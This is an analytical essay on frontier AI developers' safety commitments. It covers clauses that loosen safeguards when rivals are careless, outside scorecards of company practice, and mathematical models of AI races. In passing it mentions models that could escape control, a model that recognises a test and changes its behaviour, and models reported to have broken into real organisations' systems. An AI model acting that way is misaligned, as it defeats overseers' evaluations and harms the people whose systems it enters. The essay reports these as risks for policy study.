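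Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet its own recommendations for known weapons and for sabotage. It states no such expectation for novel weapons. It expects to lead the industry in reducing risk from automated research, but it could do that and still fall far short of its recommendation if other developers do little. The gap between what Anthropic plans and what it recommends is therefore widest for some of the most dangerous capabilities.

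Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has reversed its starting point. It used to begin with strong future safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. Now it begins with weaker ones and will raise them if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic cannot tell what its rivals are doing, which it expects to happen often, because the looser requirement now applies in that case instead of the stricter one.

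Even the recommended level of security depends on other developers. Anthropic would base it on the strongest likely attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. Developers inside the regime would not have to guard their models against one another, so cooperation would make safety cheaper as well as more effective.

Anthropic added some duties in return. It must publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals, and a Risk Report every three to six months. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high but goes ahead partly because other developers' models pose the danger anyway, it must also publish what it knows about its competitors' safeguards and what it has done to seek regulation. If that reasoning plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on policy changes, must approve the report. Anthropic has probably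 not needed to take these extra steps, since it has so far rated its own risks no higher than "low".

### The clauses at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's clause, added to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, has the most conditions. If another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that the situation has changed and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support that claim. OpenAI included the last two conditions to avoid a race to the bottom, in which each competitor lowers its safety effort because the others might, leaving all of them worse off.

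Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this passage when it appeared. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes the more basic objection that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" and that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. If so, the clause matters less at the Critical level, because OpenAI had no settled requirement to lower. In a later document on legal compliance, OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

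Google DeepMind makes a broader claim, that some safeguards do little good unless everyone adopts them. For example, if three companies hold equally dangerous models and one has weak security, a thief will target that company, and stronger security at the other two will achieve little. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on" whether others adopted similar ones. It deleted that line in September 2025, but according to Williams and colleagues the new version still describes certain safeguards as effective for society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection". The new version also allows lower security for a model whose capabilities do not differ meaningfully from those of less protected public models.

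Meta defines a model as "critical", the rating at which the company stops development, only if a catastrophe would not happen without that model. Once a rival has released a model that can do the same damage, Meta's model arguably no longer qualifies, however dangerous it is. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies this definition in practice.

They describe no case of a company publicly using such a clause. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others go ahead without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". OpenAI promised to announce any adjustment, so one should be easy to notice. Google DeepMind and Meta could loosen their requirements more quietly. They compare their models with others when they choose security levels or rate risks, so a rival's release could change the result without any announcement.

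### Three developers and one weak release

In a hypothetical example of how these clauses interact, developers A, B and C have equally capable models, and 100 people a year try to misuse each model to build a weapon. A blocks 96 percent of the attempts, and B and C each block 90 percent, so 24 attempts succeed in total each year. Then C releases a version that blocks only 40 percent. A and B consider lowering their own safeguards to 50 percent, which would still leave them more protective than C. The number of successful attempts depends on how many attackers switch from A and B to C.

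| Attackers who switch to C | A and B keep their safeguards | A and B fall to 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 160 |
| Half | 127 | 170 |
| All | 180 | 180 |

If nobody switches, C's release adds 50 successful attempts and the response from A and B adds another 86, so the response does more damage than the release that prompted it. If everybody switches, 180 attempts succeed whatever A and B do, so their strong safeguards no longer protect anyone.

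OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the careless developer constrains A only weakly here, because on its own it would let A fall to 41 percent. The condition about overall risk is what prevents that fall. It would clearly forbid the change if no attackers switched and clearly allow it if they all did. If half switched, the change would raise the total by about a third, which ought to count as a meaningful increase, but A would have to know how attackers behave to discover this.

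Anthropic's old footnote set no minimum based on C's safeguards. Under it, B could have argued for blocking 50 percent of attempts, or less, on the ground that it added little to the risk. Version 3.4 is stricter about existing safeguards. B would have to keep blocking 90 percent, because Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its present protections against known weapons. The weakness is that the same 90 percent could allow more harm with the next model. Suppose that each successful attack then does twice as much harm, and that the recommended safeguards would block 99 percent of attempts. If no attackers switch and B stays at 90 percent, its ten successful attacks would do as much harm as 20 do today, so its contribution to the danger would double even though it had not weakened its safeguards. At 99 percent, the one successful attack would do as much harm as two do today.

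Small increases can also add up. If A and B each keep finding reasons to loosen their policies, and no single change raises the total by more than 5 percent, ten changes could raise it from 74 to about 121. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. The companies could prevent it by measuring every change against the total on a fixed date, so that earlier increases still count.

In reality, some attackers probably would not switch. To do so, they would have to know that C's model was the weak one and be able to move to it easily. Williams and colleagues doubt that either condition always holds. They also think attackers would probably gain something from using two weakly protected models together. The case for loosening safeguards is even weaker for accidents, such as a chatbot encouraging a suicidal user, because the harm grows with the number of people exposed. It is also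 weaker for loss of control, because each risky model adds its own chance of escaping.

To use its clause honestly, a company would also have to judge a rival's model, which is hard when it struggles to judge its own. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with Level 3 protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. Rivals also keep some safeguards secret and report results from tests that are difficult to compare. The dangerous mistakes are overrating a rival's capabilities and underrating its safeguards. Either can make a company think it may loosen its own safeguards, and the company has a commercial reason to make both mistakes.

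### Whether to promise a lone pause

Anthropic's defence of version 3 is strongest if most attackers would switch to a rival's less protected model. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. This may be right for misuse, since a determined attacker needs only one poorly protected model. The argument is less convincing for a danger that starts inside the company. If Anthropic were about to train a model that might escape its control, pausing would remove that risk for as long as the pause lasted, no matter what OpenAI did. The total risk from all developers could still rise if a more reckless one took the lead, a possibility that researchers try to weigh with formal models of competition.

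Critics can reply that a promise that lapses under competition fails when it is most needed. Williams and Freund were themselves "rather negative" about the rewrite at first. They argue that under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have attracted public scrutiny and possibly regulators, while a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic thought the danger serious. They do not expect the same effect from a Risk Report that describes the risk as unacceptable and then justifies the release.

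They became more positive after comparing the new policy with what Anthropic would realistically have done under the old one. They already thought the company was unlikely to pause. It could have left the promise in the policy and then used the footnote, but that would have given it a reason to argue that its added risk was small even when it was not. They preferred a company that is open about its limits to one that makes promises it will not keep. Anthropic's defenders also argue that the old policy discouraged candour, because admitting that a model had crossed a high threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. That is a real problem, and removing the penalty may well make reports franker, but an honest report will then have fewer consequences.

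The collective problem does not explain everything that Anthropic left out. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have promised minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or board approval before releasing any model above a certain capability. Neither promise would weaken its competitive position much, so rivals' behaviour is a poor reason for omitting them. Williams and Freund also argued in March 2026 that a company that sees regulation as the solution should campaign for it harder than Anthropic was.

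Another worry is that exceptions can spread between companies, just as good practice can. Anthropic widened its footnote in October 2024, and Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI published their own versions between February and April 2025, though the timing does not prove that they copied Anthropic. Williams and Freund feared that others would use version 3 as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding anything like the Risk Reports. By July 2026, outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has long campaigned on extreme AI risks, had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

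A company can also escape a promise by redefining the threshold, without mentioning rivals. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026 and its threshold for automated research in July. Under the July wording, a model would not cross the threshold even if AI were dramatically speeding up research, as long as other factors slowed progress enough to keep the overall pace steady. Mowshowitz wants companies to honour thresholds even when they think a particular crossing should not count, "because that is what commitments are for". He would still let them loosen a rule on good evidence, since a company that could never loosen its rules would have to start with weak ones.

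Anthropic mostly decides for itself whether the evidence is good enough. Its policy requires a full outside review of a Risk Report only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at other times, but Mowshowitz notes that it did not do so for the August report. Anthropic also commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it has followed its main procedures, but not whether its judgments about risk or its rivals were correct.

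## Outside assessments of promises and practice

Several outside groups grade developers on what they have published, which doesn't require the developers' permission. The most prominent scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which comes out twice a year. For the July edition, seven reviewers graded nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Six of the reviewers are academics. The seventh, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation.

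The reviewers worked from 37 indicators, each a specific practice or result, such as whether a company pays outsiders to report flaws in its models. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment (six), current harms (nine), safety frameworks (four), existential safety (four), governance and accountability (four), and information sharing (ten). Existential safety means a company's preparation for systems that could match or exceed human abilities, including how it would keep control of them.

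Staff at the institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from system cards, policies, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent each company 35 questions on subjects companies seldom disclose, such as whistleblowing and the internal use of new models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. The reviewers then graded the companies from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0) in the domains that matched their expertise, and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get each company's overall score.

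### Low grades, even for the leaders

| Company | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Grade, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | F | Yes |
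| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | F | No |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | Not included | 0.33 | F | F | No |

Existential safety was the weakest domain, and even a D+ may be too generous for the leaders' plans. Two of its four indicators cover safety research, either the company's own or outside work it supports, and the other two cover the company's strategy and internal controls. The reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which scored above the rest only because of their record of doing research and supporting outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". Another objected to relying on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because "detection is not prevention". That is true, but detection can still lead to prevention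 if a company stops when it finds something alarming. Detection is less useful now that the leading developers have weakened their promises to pause.

On risk assessment, the reviewers found that no company had run an uplift trial on the flagship model they examined, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its own tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use, a gap much like the one Anthropic had with Mythos Preview.

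The reviewers sometimes compared a company's policy with its conduct. They thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. They gave xAI an F for current harms, citing reports that its model Grok had produced sexual abuse images of children on a large scale. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Such policies matter for the other grades because employees are often the only people who could reveal that a company's documents are wrong.

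### What changed after December

The average score fell from 1.56 in the December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) to 1.27 in July. About two-fifths of that fall comes from adding Mistral, which the December edition did not cover. The institute also added two indicators on current harms, one on how companies respond to serious incidents and one on military use. Two of the eight reviewers left and one joined. Small changes in score therefore mean little. OpenAI, for example, dropped from C+ to C because it lost 0.03 points, which put it below the 2.3 boundary.

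The larger changes are harder to dismiss, and they are mostly among the lower-scoring companies. Of the eight companies in both editions, the top three lost a combined 0.11 points, while the other five lost a combined 1.20, even though Meta improved. The gap between the two groups' averages grew from 1.28 to 1.48. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, the institute's announcement of the December edition, had already described a growing divide between leaders and stragglers.

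Some of the movement in the rankings probably reflects companies' willingness to answer the survey. xAI completed it in December but not in July, and fell from fourth place to seventh. Meta did the opposite and rose from sixth to fourth. Answering the survey is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, and the answers give reviewers evidence on other indicators. xAI's information-sharing grade fell from C to D, while Meta's rose from D- to D+. But reviewers also criticized xAI for problems that completing the survey might not have resolved, such as "gaping holes" in its tests for dangerous capabilities.

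Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- over the same months in which the company dropped its promise to pause. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers also credited Anthropic with detailed definitions, a named officer responsible for the policy, and outside reviews of its risk reports. Both judgments are reasonable, but anyone who looked only at the grade would conclude that Anthropic's commitments had become stronger.

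The Index may also change what companies do. In December the institute urged Meta to complete the survey, and Meta completed the next one. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He has an interest in saying so. Meta was also facing legal deadlines in Europe and the United States, so the Index may have had little to do with Meta's improved framework.

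### How much better the written policies could be

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed only the frameworks, comparing them with risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They scored twelve companies on 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups. Within each group, they gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important.

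A framework could score from 0 percent on each criterion, for not mentioning the subject, to 100 percent, for an exemplary commitment. A bare mention scored 10 percent and a partial treatment 25 percent. One criterion was whether the company states the most risk it will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths. A firm "we will" scored higher than "we may consider", because outsiders can check only the firm commitment.

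Anthropic scored 34 percent and OpenAI 33, followed by G42 of Abu Dhabi (24), Meta (21), Google DeepMind (20), Microsoft and Amazon (18 each), xAI and Nvidia (16 each), Magic (11), Naver (10) and Cohere (8). The median was 18 percent.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of a hypothetical company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion. If there were two equally weighted criteria, and one company scored 50 and 10 percent while another scored 10 and 50 percent, each would score 30 percent overall, but the peer ceiling would be 50 percent. The peer ceiling for the real frameworks was 54 percent.

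| Part of risk management | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governing decisions about risk | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

A shared standard could therefore triple the median score by requiring only what at least one competitor has already promised. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could borrow most from other industries. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive risk officer was also zero. It is hard to blame competition for the absence of these measures, since they are fairly ordinary, need no scientific breakthrough, and would delay a release only if someone found a problem.

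A company that matched its best-scoring peer on every measure would still reach only about half of the benchmark. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk they would accept, and none scored above 10 percent on looking for kinds of danger not yet identified. Copying rivals would therefore leave large gaps in both areas.

The scores measure promises, not the quality of the work behind them. A company could score well for setting a capability threshold that is far too high or hiring an auditor who knows too little. It could also score well and then break its promises. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing test results. California's fines make detailed promises more credible, but they also give companies a reason to make vaguer ones.

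Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so its first place in the ranking does not reflect the weaker commitments of February 2026. They also work or worked for SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped G42 write the framework that came third. They disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check each of G42's marks.

### Whether companies kept their promises

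Checking whether a company kept its promises is harder than assessing the promises as written. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check the 2023 commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* By then 16 companies had signed: the original seven, eight more in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

Wang and colleagues turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored companies only on what they had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. It got zero if the researchers found no such evidence, even if it had done the work in private. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on about 76 percent. The whole team settled the rest.

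The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73), and Apple scored lowest at 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74 percent, against 41 percent for the other ten companies. This gap does not show that membership made them more careful, because the Forum's members are among the largest developers and have the most models to document. Belonging to the Forum also helped them earn points for sharing information about risks, but those points can explain only a small part of the 33-percentage-point gap.

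Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent. (The results section of the paper gives 22.9 percent, but the individual scores fit the lower figure.) Eleven companies scored zero. Some of them may have had good security but not disclosed it, since publishing the details could help a thief. Others had little to protect because they mostly did not develop models themselves. The average for watermarking was much higher, at 92 percent, partly because companies that made no audio or image models passed automatically.

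The wording of the promises made some indicators almost impossible to judge. The companies had agreed to protect children, for instance, without saying how. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for working with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. They recommended that future commitments specify what evidence would count as success, and that companies report publicly on what they have done, perhaps six months after signing.

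These results describe the companies as they were two years ago, and later measurements cover other things. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers became less transparent about their models in 2025, after improving the year before. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute considered the Seoul commitments as one indicator among many, and found that Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) still had no framework in June 2026. Neither measurement repeats the White House test, so they don't show whether a typical signatory has moved up or down from 53 percent.

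### Why nobody has to answer for a broken promise

A low score has no automatic consequence, and Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that this is a basic defect of voluntary commitments. He rated six ways of governing AI on six dimensions drawn from political theory, using four levels: strong, adequate, strained and failing. Voluntary commitments by frontier developers did worst. They were failing on four dimensions:

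- legitimacy, because no public body authorised the rules;
- accountability;
- non-domination, because the people affected cannot contest a company's decisions;
- resilience, because nothing takes over if a company's own safety system breaks down.

He rated them strained on the other two, which are the ability to correct or stop a system and placing authority at the right level of government.

For Rost, accountability requires that outsiders can see what a company does, and that an independent body can demand an explanation and impose a penalty. He concluded that voluntary commitments meet none of these three conditions. As an example, he cited Anthropic, which revised its policy in May 2025 in a way that some observers thought weakened it. No outside body could object, require a justification or punish the company. By contrast, he rated accountability as strong for medical devices that use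 AI, because the US Food and Drug Administration examines them before sale, hears arguments about them in public committees and can order a recall.

Rost's verdict on the first part now looks too harsh, since METR's May review of Anthropic drew on unpublished material and outsiders learned a lot from the company's risk reports. But a critical review is not a penalty, and developers can be fined under laws, not under the pledges. The rating for the pledges themselves therefore seems right, mainly because they lack the second and third parts. The scorecards do not provide these either. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI ignored the institute's survey, and the institute could only lower their grades.

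Rost made all the ratings himself and offers them as hypotheses for others to test. He also points out that his sample cannot show whether voluntary commitments do badly because they are voluntary or because the systems they govern have become too capable for overseers to evaluate. A regulator with the power to recall models would fix much of the first problem, but it would still struggle to evaluate a model that recognises a test and changes its behaviour.

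### What the grades leave out

Anthropic and OpenAI hold the top two places in the Index, the ranking of frameworks and the White House study. That agreement is some evidence that they are more careful than most of their rivals. But all three assessments reward companies for publishing documents, so a secretive company with excellent safeguards would do badly in all of them. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its Index has to assume companies' reports are truthful. The institute also cannot judge how well companies protect their model weights, one of the most important safeguards, because they rarely disclose enough.

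A scorecard can also miss harm that has already happened. The July edition's evidence cutoff was eight weeks before Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems, so the company's B- for current harms does not reflect those incidents.

Several of the reviewers share the institute's concerns about advanced AI, as Axios cautioned. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the institute in December that he wanted proof that the annual risk of losing control was as low as one in a hundred million, according to Cumming. No developer could provide that proof today. In July another reviewer, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's website.

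One indicator is whether a company has endorsed the institute's own statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could reject that policy and still run its models safely. This indicator probably has little effect on the results, since it would make up one-sixtieth of the overall score if the reviewers weighted the indicators in its domain equally. Severe reviewers also tend to lower every company's grade, so their views cast more doubt on Anthropic's C+ than on its rank above xAI. The institute could help readers judge this by publishing the reviewers' individual grades, which it keeps confidential. Without them, readers can't tell whether a C means that the reviewers agreed or that they were split between B and D.

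Few companies have publicly responded to their grades. Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add the safety controls they need, and that it is dangerous, too, for a few companies to decide in private what is safe. The second concern is reasonable, and a customer may well know better than Mistral what controls a hospital or a bank needs. But customers can also remove controls. Openness does not explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised in Seoul, since Meta has released open-weight models and published a framework.

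The replies to the December edition were less substantive. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI companies’ safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025), Google DeepMind said it would keep improving safety and governance as its models advanced, and xAI sent what looked like an automated message accusing the media of lying.

An average can hide the companies that matter most. In July, the nine companies averaged 1.27, but three of them averaged 2.32 and the other six averaged 0.75. The industry average would have been the same if all nine had scored 1.27, but someone who wants help with a weapon would much prefer the actual split, provided that one of the six lower-scoring companies has a capable enough model. The institute does not weight its scores by capability, so the Index cannot show how often low-scoring companies have such models.

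## Mathematical models of competing developers

A scorecard can show how careful each company is, but not how careful it would be with fewer rivals or a smaller prize. Nobody can vary those conditions in the real industry, so researchers describe a simplified race in equations and work out what each competitor would do in its own interest. The conclusions follow strictly from the assumptions, but the assumptions may fit real companies badly, so it matters which assumptions change the conclusions.

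### A race decided by one score

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described a model of a race that many later papers build on. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise, there is a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

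A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How much it values a rival's success depends on "enmity". At enmity 0, it values a rival's success as much as its own. At 0.5, it values a rival's success half as much, and at 1, no more than a disaster.

Suppose that enmity is 0.5, that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is 0.3 ahead of the second team. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, the second team can win by choosing just under 0.5. That gives it an expected payoff of nearly 0.5, against 0.4 (half of 0.8) if it lets the leader win, so it will undercut the leader. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its safety to 0.6. The second team would then have to go below 0.3 to win, and it can get 0.3 by losing, so it gains nothing by undercutting. In general, the winner's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. In this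 example the chance of disaster is 40 percent, even though the leader always wins and the second team never undercuts it.

To see what happens on average, Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's capability at random from a range. A wide range means that skill matters more than skimping on safety. If capabilities run from 0 to 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
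|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Adding teams raises the risk in every row, partly because the leader is likely to have a smaller lead. But it can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. With enmity at 0.5 and capabilities from 0 to 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

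More surprisingly, risk is lowest when capabilities are unknown, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind also knows that it must cut safety to stay ahead. But this result depends on the model used. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites a later model, by two of its authors and a colleague, in which revealing capabilities usually lowers the risk. The exception is a fierce race in which cutting safety almost guarantees victory.

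Enmity is easier to change than skill, and sharing the prize is one way to reduce it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by every company to donate part of any enormous profits. Suppose that the companies in the example above each pledge half the prize to causes that they value 60 percent as much as keeping the money. The second company then has less to lose by being beaten, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.96, and the chance of disaster falls from 40 percent to 4 percent. The weakness is enforcement because, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge, a company that wins such a race may be powerful enough to avoid paying.

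### When regulation and cheaper computing help

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models companies that race over many rounds and copy whichever strategy earns more. A careless company moves faster than a careful one, say 1.5 times as fast, but risks a setback that wipes out all its gains. The results depend on how near the final prize is.

When the prize is near, it outweighs anything the companies earn along the way. Two careless companies then reach and split the prize 1.5 times as fast as two careful ones, which is worth the gamble for both if the risk of a setback is below 33 percent. In that range, a rule that forces them to be careful only slows useful work. Above 78 percent, caution spreads without any rule. Regulation helps between 33 and 78 percent, where both companies would do better if both were careful, but carelessness spreads because a careless company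 that competes with a careful one takes the whole prize. With more than two competitors, regulation helps over a wider range of risk, and there is no longer a range where caution spreads by itself.

If the prize is far off, the dilemma can reverse, and companies may be more careful than is good for them collectively. Han and colleagues recommend encouraging faster work in that case. But their model defines social welfare as the average payoff of the companies in the race. The public would not accept a 30 percent chance of an engineered pandemic just because two developers finished sooner. The model's thresholds show when regulation would help the developers, but regulation would help everyone else at much lower levels of risk.

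*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a similar game, designed for human players. If players must choose between always being safe and always being unsafe, both patterns are stable when the maximum private risk is between about 52 and 92 percent. In that range, a group could end up in either pattern, depending on what its members expect of one another.

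Cheaper computing power can also either reduce or increase the risk of disaster. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, companies buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. More computing power improves both, but better performance can make a system harder to keep safe. Suppose a company quadruples the computing power it uses for each, doubling its performance and the output of its safety work. If the doubled performance makes the system 1.4 times as hard to keep safe, odds of 4 to 1 against a disaster improve to about 5.7 to 1. If it makes the system 2.8 times as hard to keep safe, the odds worsen to about 2.8 to 1. A tax on computing power would therefore make the race more dangerous in the first case and safer in the second.

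A government could also subsidise one company. A large enough subsidy makes the race very safe, because rivals can no longer compete and the subsidised company can focus on safety. A smaller subsidy can make the race less safe, even if the company is somewhat more careful than its rivals, because a rival may cut corners on safety to keep up. This complicates the argument that a careful company does good by staying at the frontier, since helping it may not make the race safer unless its advantage is large. Jensen and colleagues checked these results numerically for many values but did not prove them.

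### Three companies in a dangerous period

Gan's working paper *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026) quantifies one stage of the race, from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

In the model, three companies have equal computing power, which doubles every six months. At full speed, each uses 50 percent of it for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent to serve customers. Quadrupling the computing power for capability research only doubles its pace, but better AI models also help with the research, making it ten times as productive by the end. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months, and half of the progress comes in the last three.

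The model has two sources of danger. Keeping an AI system of a given capability in use adds some danger every month, and training a more capable one adds danger with each gain in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both. A year of safety research at the usual level reduces all later danger by about 64%, even if capability research stops during that year. Slowing down therefore gives companies more safety knowledge at each level of capability but also exposes them to each level for longer. If safety knowledge did not grow, slowing down would only lengthen the exposure, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down.

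Gan measures the value of delay by how much one more month lowers the cumulative hazard, the danger added up over the whole period. A cumulative hazard of 0.12, for example, means about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. Companies deciding together would accept another month of delay if it lowered the cumulative hazard by just 0.0025, because they would lose only a month's interest on future profits. A company deciding alone would require a reduction of 0.083, 33 times as much.

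The hazard externality explains part of the difference. A catastrophe would destroy the value of all three companies, but the one that speeds up counts only its own loss. This triples the hurdle to 0.75 percent, and the contest for commercial leadership adds another 7.5 percentage points. A company that arrives a year before two equal rivals raises its chance of winning the prize from 33 to 55 percent. If all three arrive a year earlier, none of them improves its chances, so they take the extra risk for very little gain.

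The full formula for the hurdle is Nr + κ(N − 1)π. N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an early arrival improves a company's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. With N = 3, r = 0.0025, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hurdle is 0.0825.

| Scenario | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
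|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, with a prize that does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule nearly halts capability research. The companies still finish because total computing power grows almost 2,900-fold in 69 months, so 0.06 percent of the final total is more than a company's entire stock at the start. A delay of at most 12 months is easier to imagine and achieves 28 of the 69 percentage points of risk reduction.

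The contest accounts for about 65 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule, averaged over the two orders in which Gan removed the contest and the hazard externality. Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent. If the externality is removed first, companies count all the harm they add but still compete for the prize. They then spend 3.1 percent on research and face a 33 percent chance of catastrophe. The two effects multiply each other because a company that ignores two-thirds of the damage treats every reason to hurry as three times as strong.

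### Restraint, openness and audits

If one company alone adopts the common rule's research share, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about 27 percent of the reduction achieved when the rule binds every company. That 18-point drop would be a very large benefit from one company's decision, although Gan presents it as a weak result. However, by the model's formulas, the company would arrive about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from 33 percent to about 1 percent.

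Rivals could speed up in response to a small act of restraint. When one company in a three-company race holds back slightly, the other two slow down if the prize is worth more than three times the value a company has without it, and speed up if it is worth less. Gan set this ratio at exactly three, so a small change in it would determine whether rivals slow down or speed up.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful about restraint. According to their university's summary (UChicago Harris, 2026), a company in their model that credibly commits to moving cautiously should lead its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. In both models, a large, credible act of restraint slows rivals somewhat, but neither model establishes whether they slow enough to make up for what the first company loses by holding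 back.

Open publication has a much larger effect in Gan's model, and it reduces research, although people usually expect openness to speed up a technology by sparing rivals from repeating work. If every company publishes its capability findings immediately, all three advance together, so nobody can get ahead and the contest disappears. The hazard externality also disappears, because a company's research now brings everyone's arrival forward and adds to everyone's danger in the same proportion. The company therefore balances the two just as a common rule would, and research falls to the same 0.06 percent.

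In practice, publication would fall short of this ideal. Even a short delay gives the publishing company a head start, and companies could keep their best research private. Foreign rivals would also learn from the findings. Gan interprets catastrophe as misalignment, so the calculation leaves out the risk that published findings could help people misuse AI.

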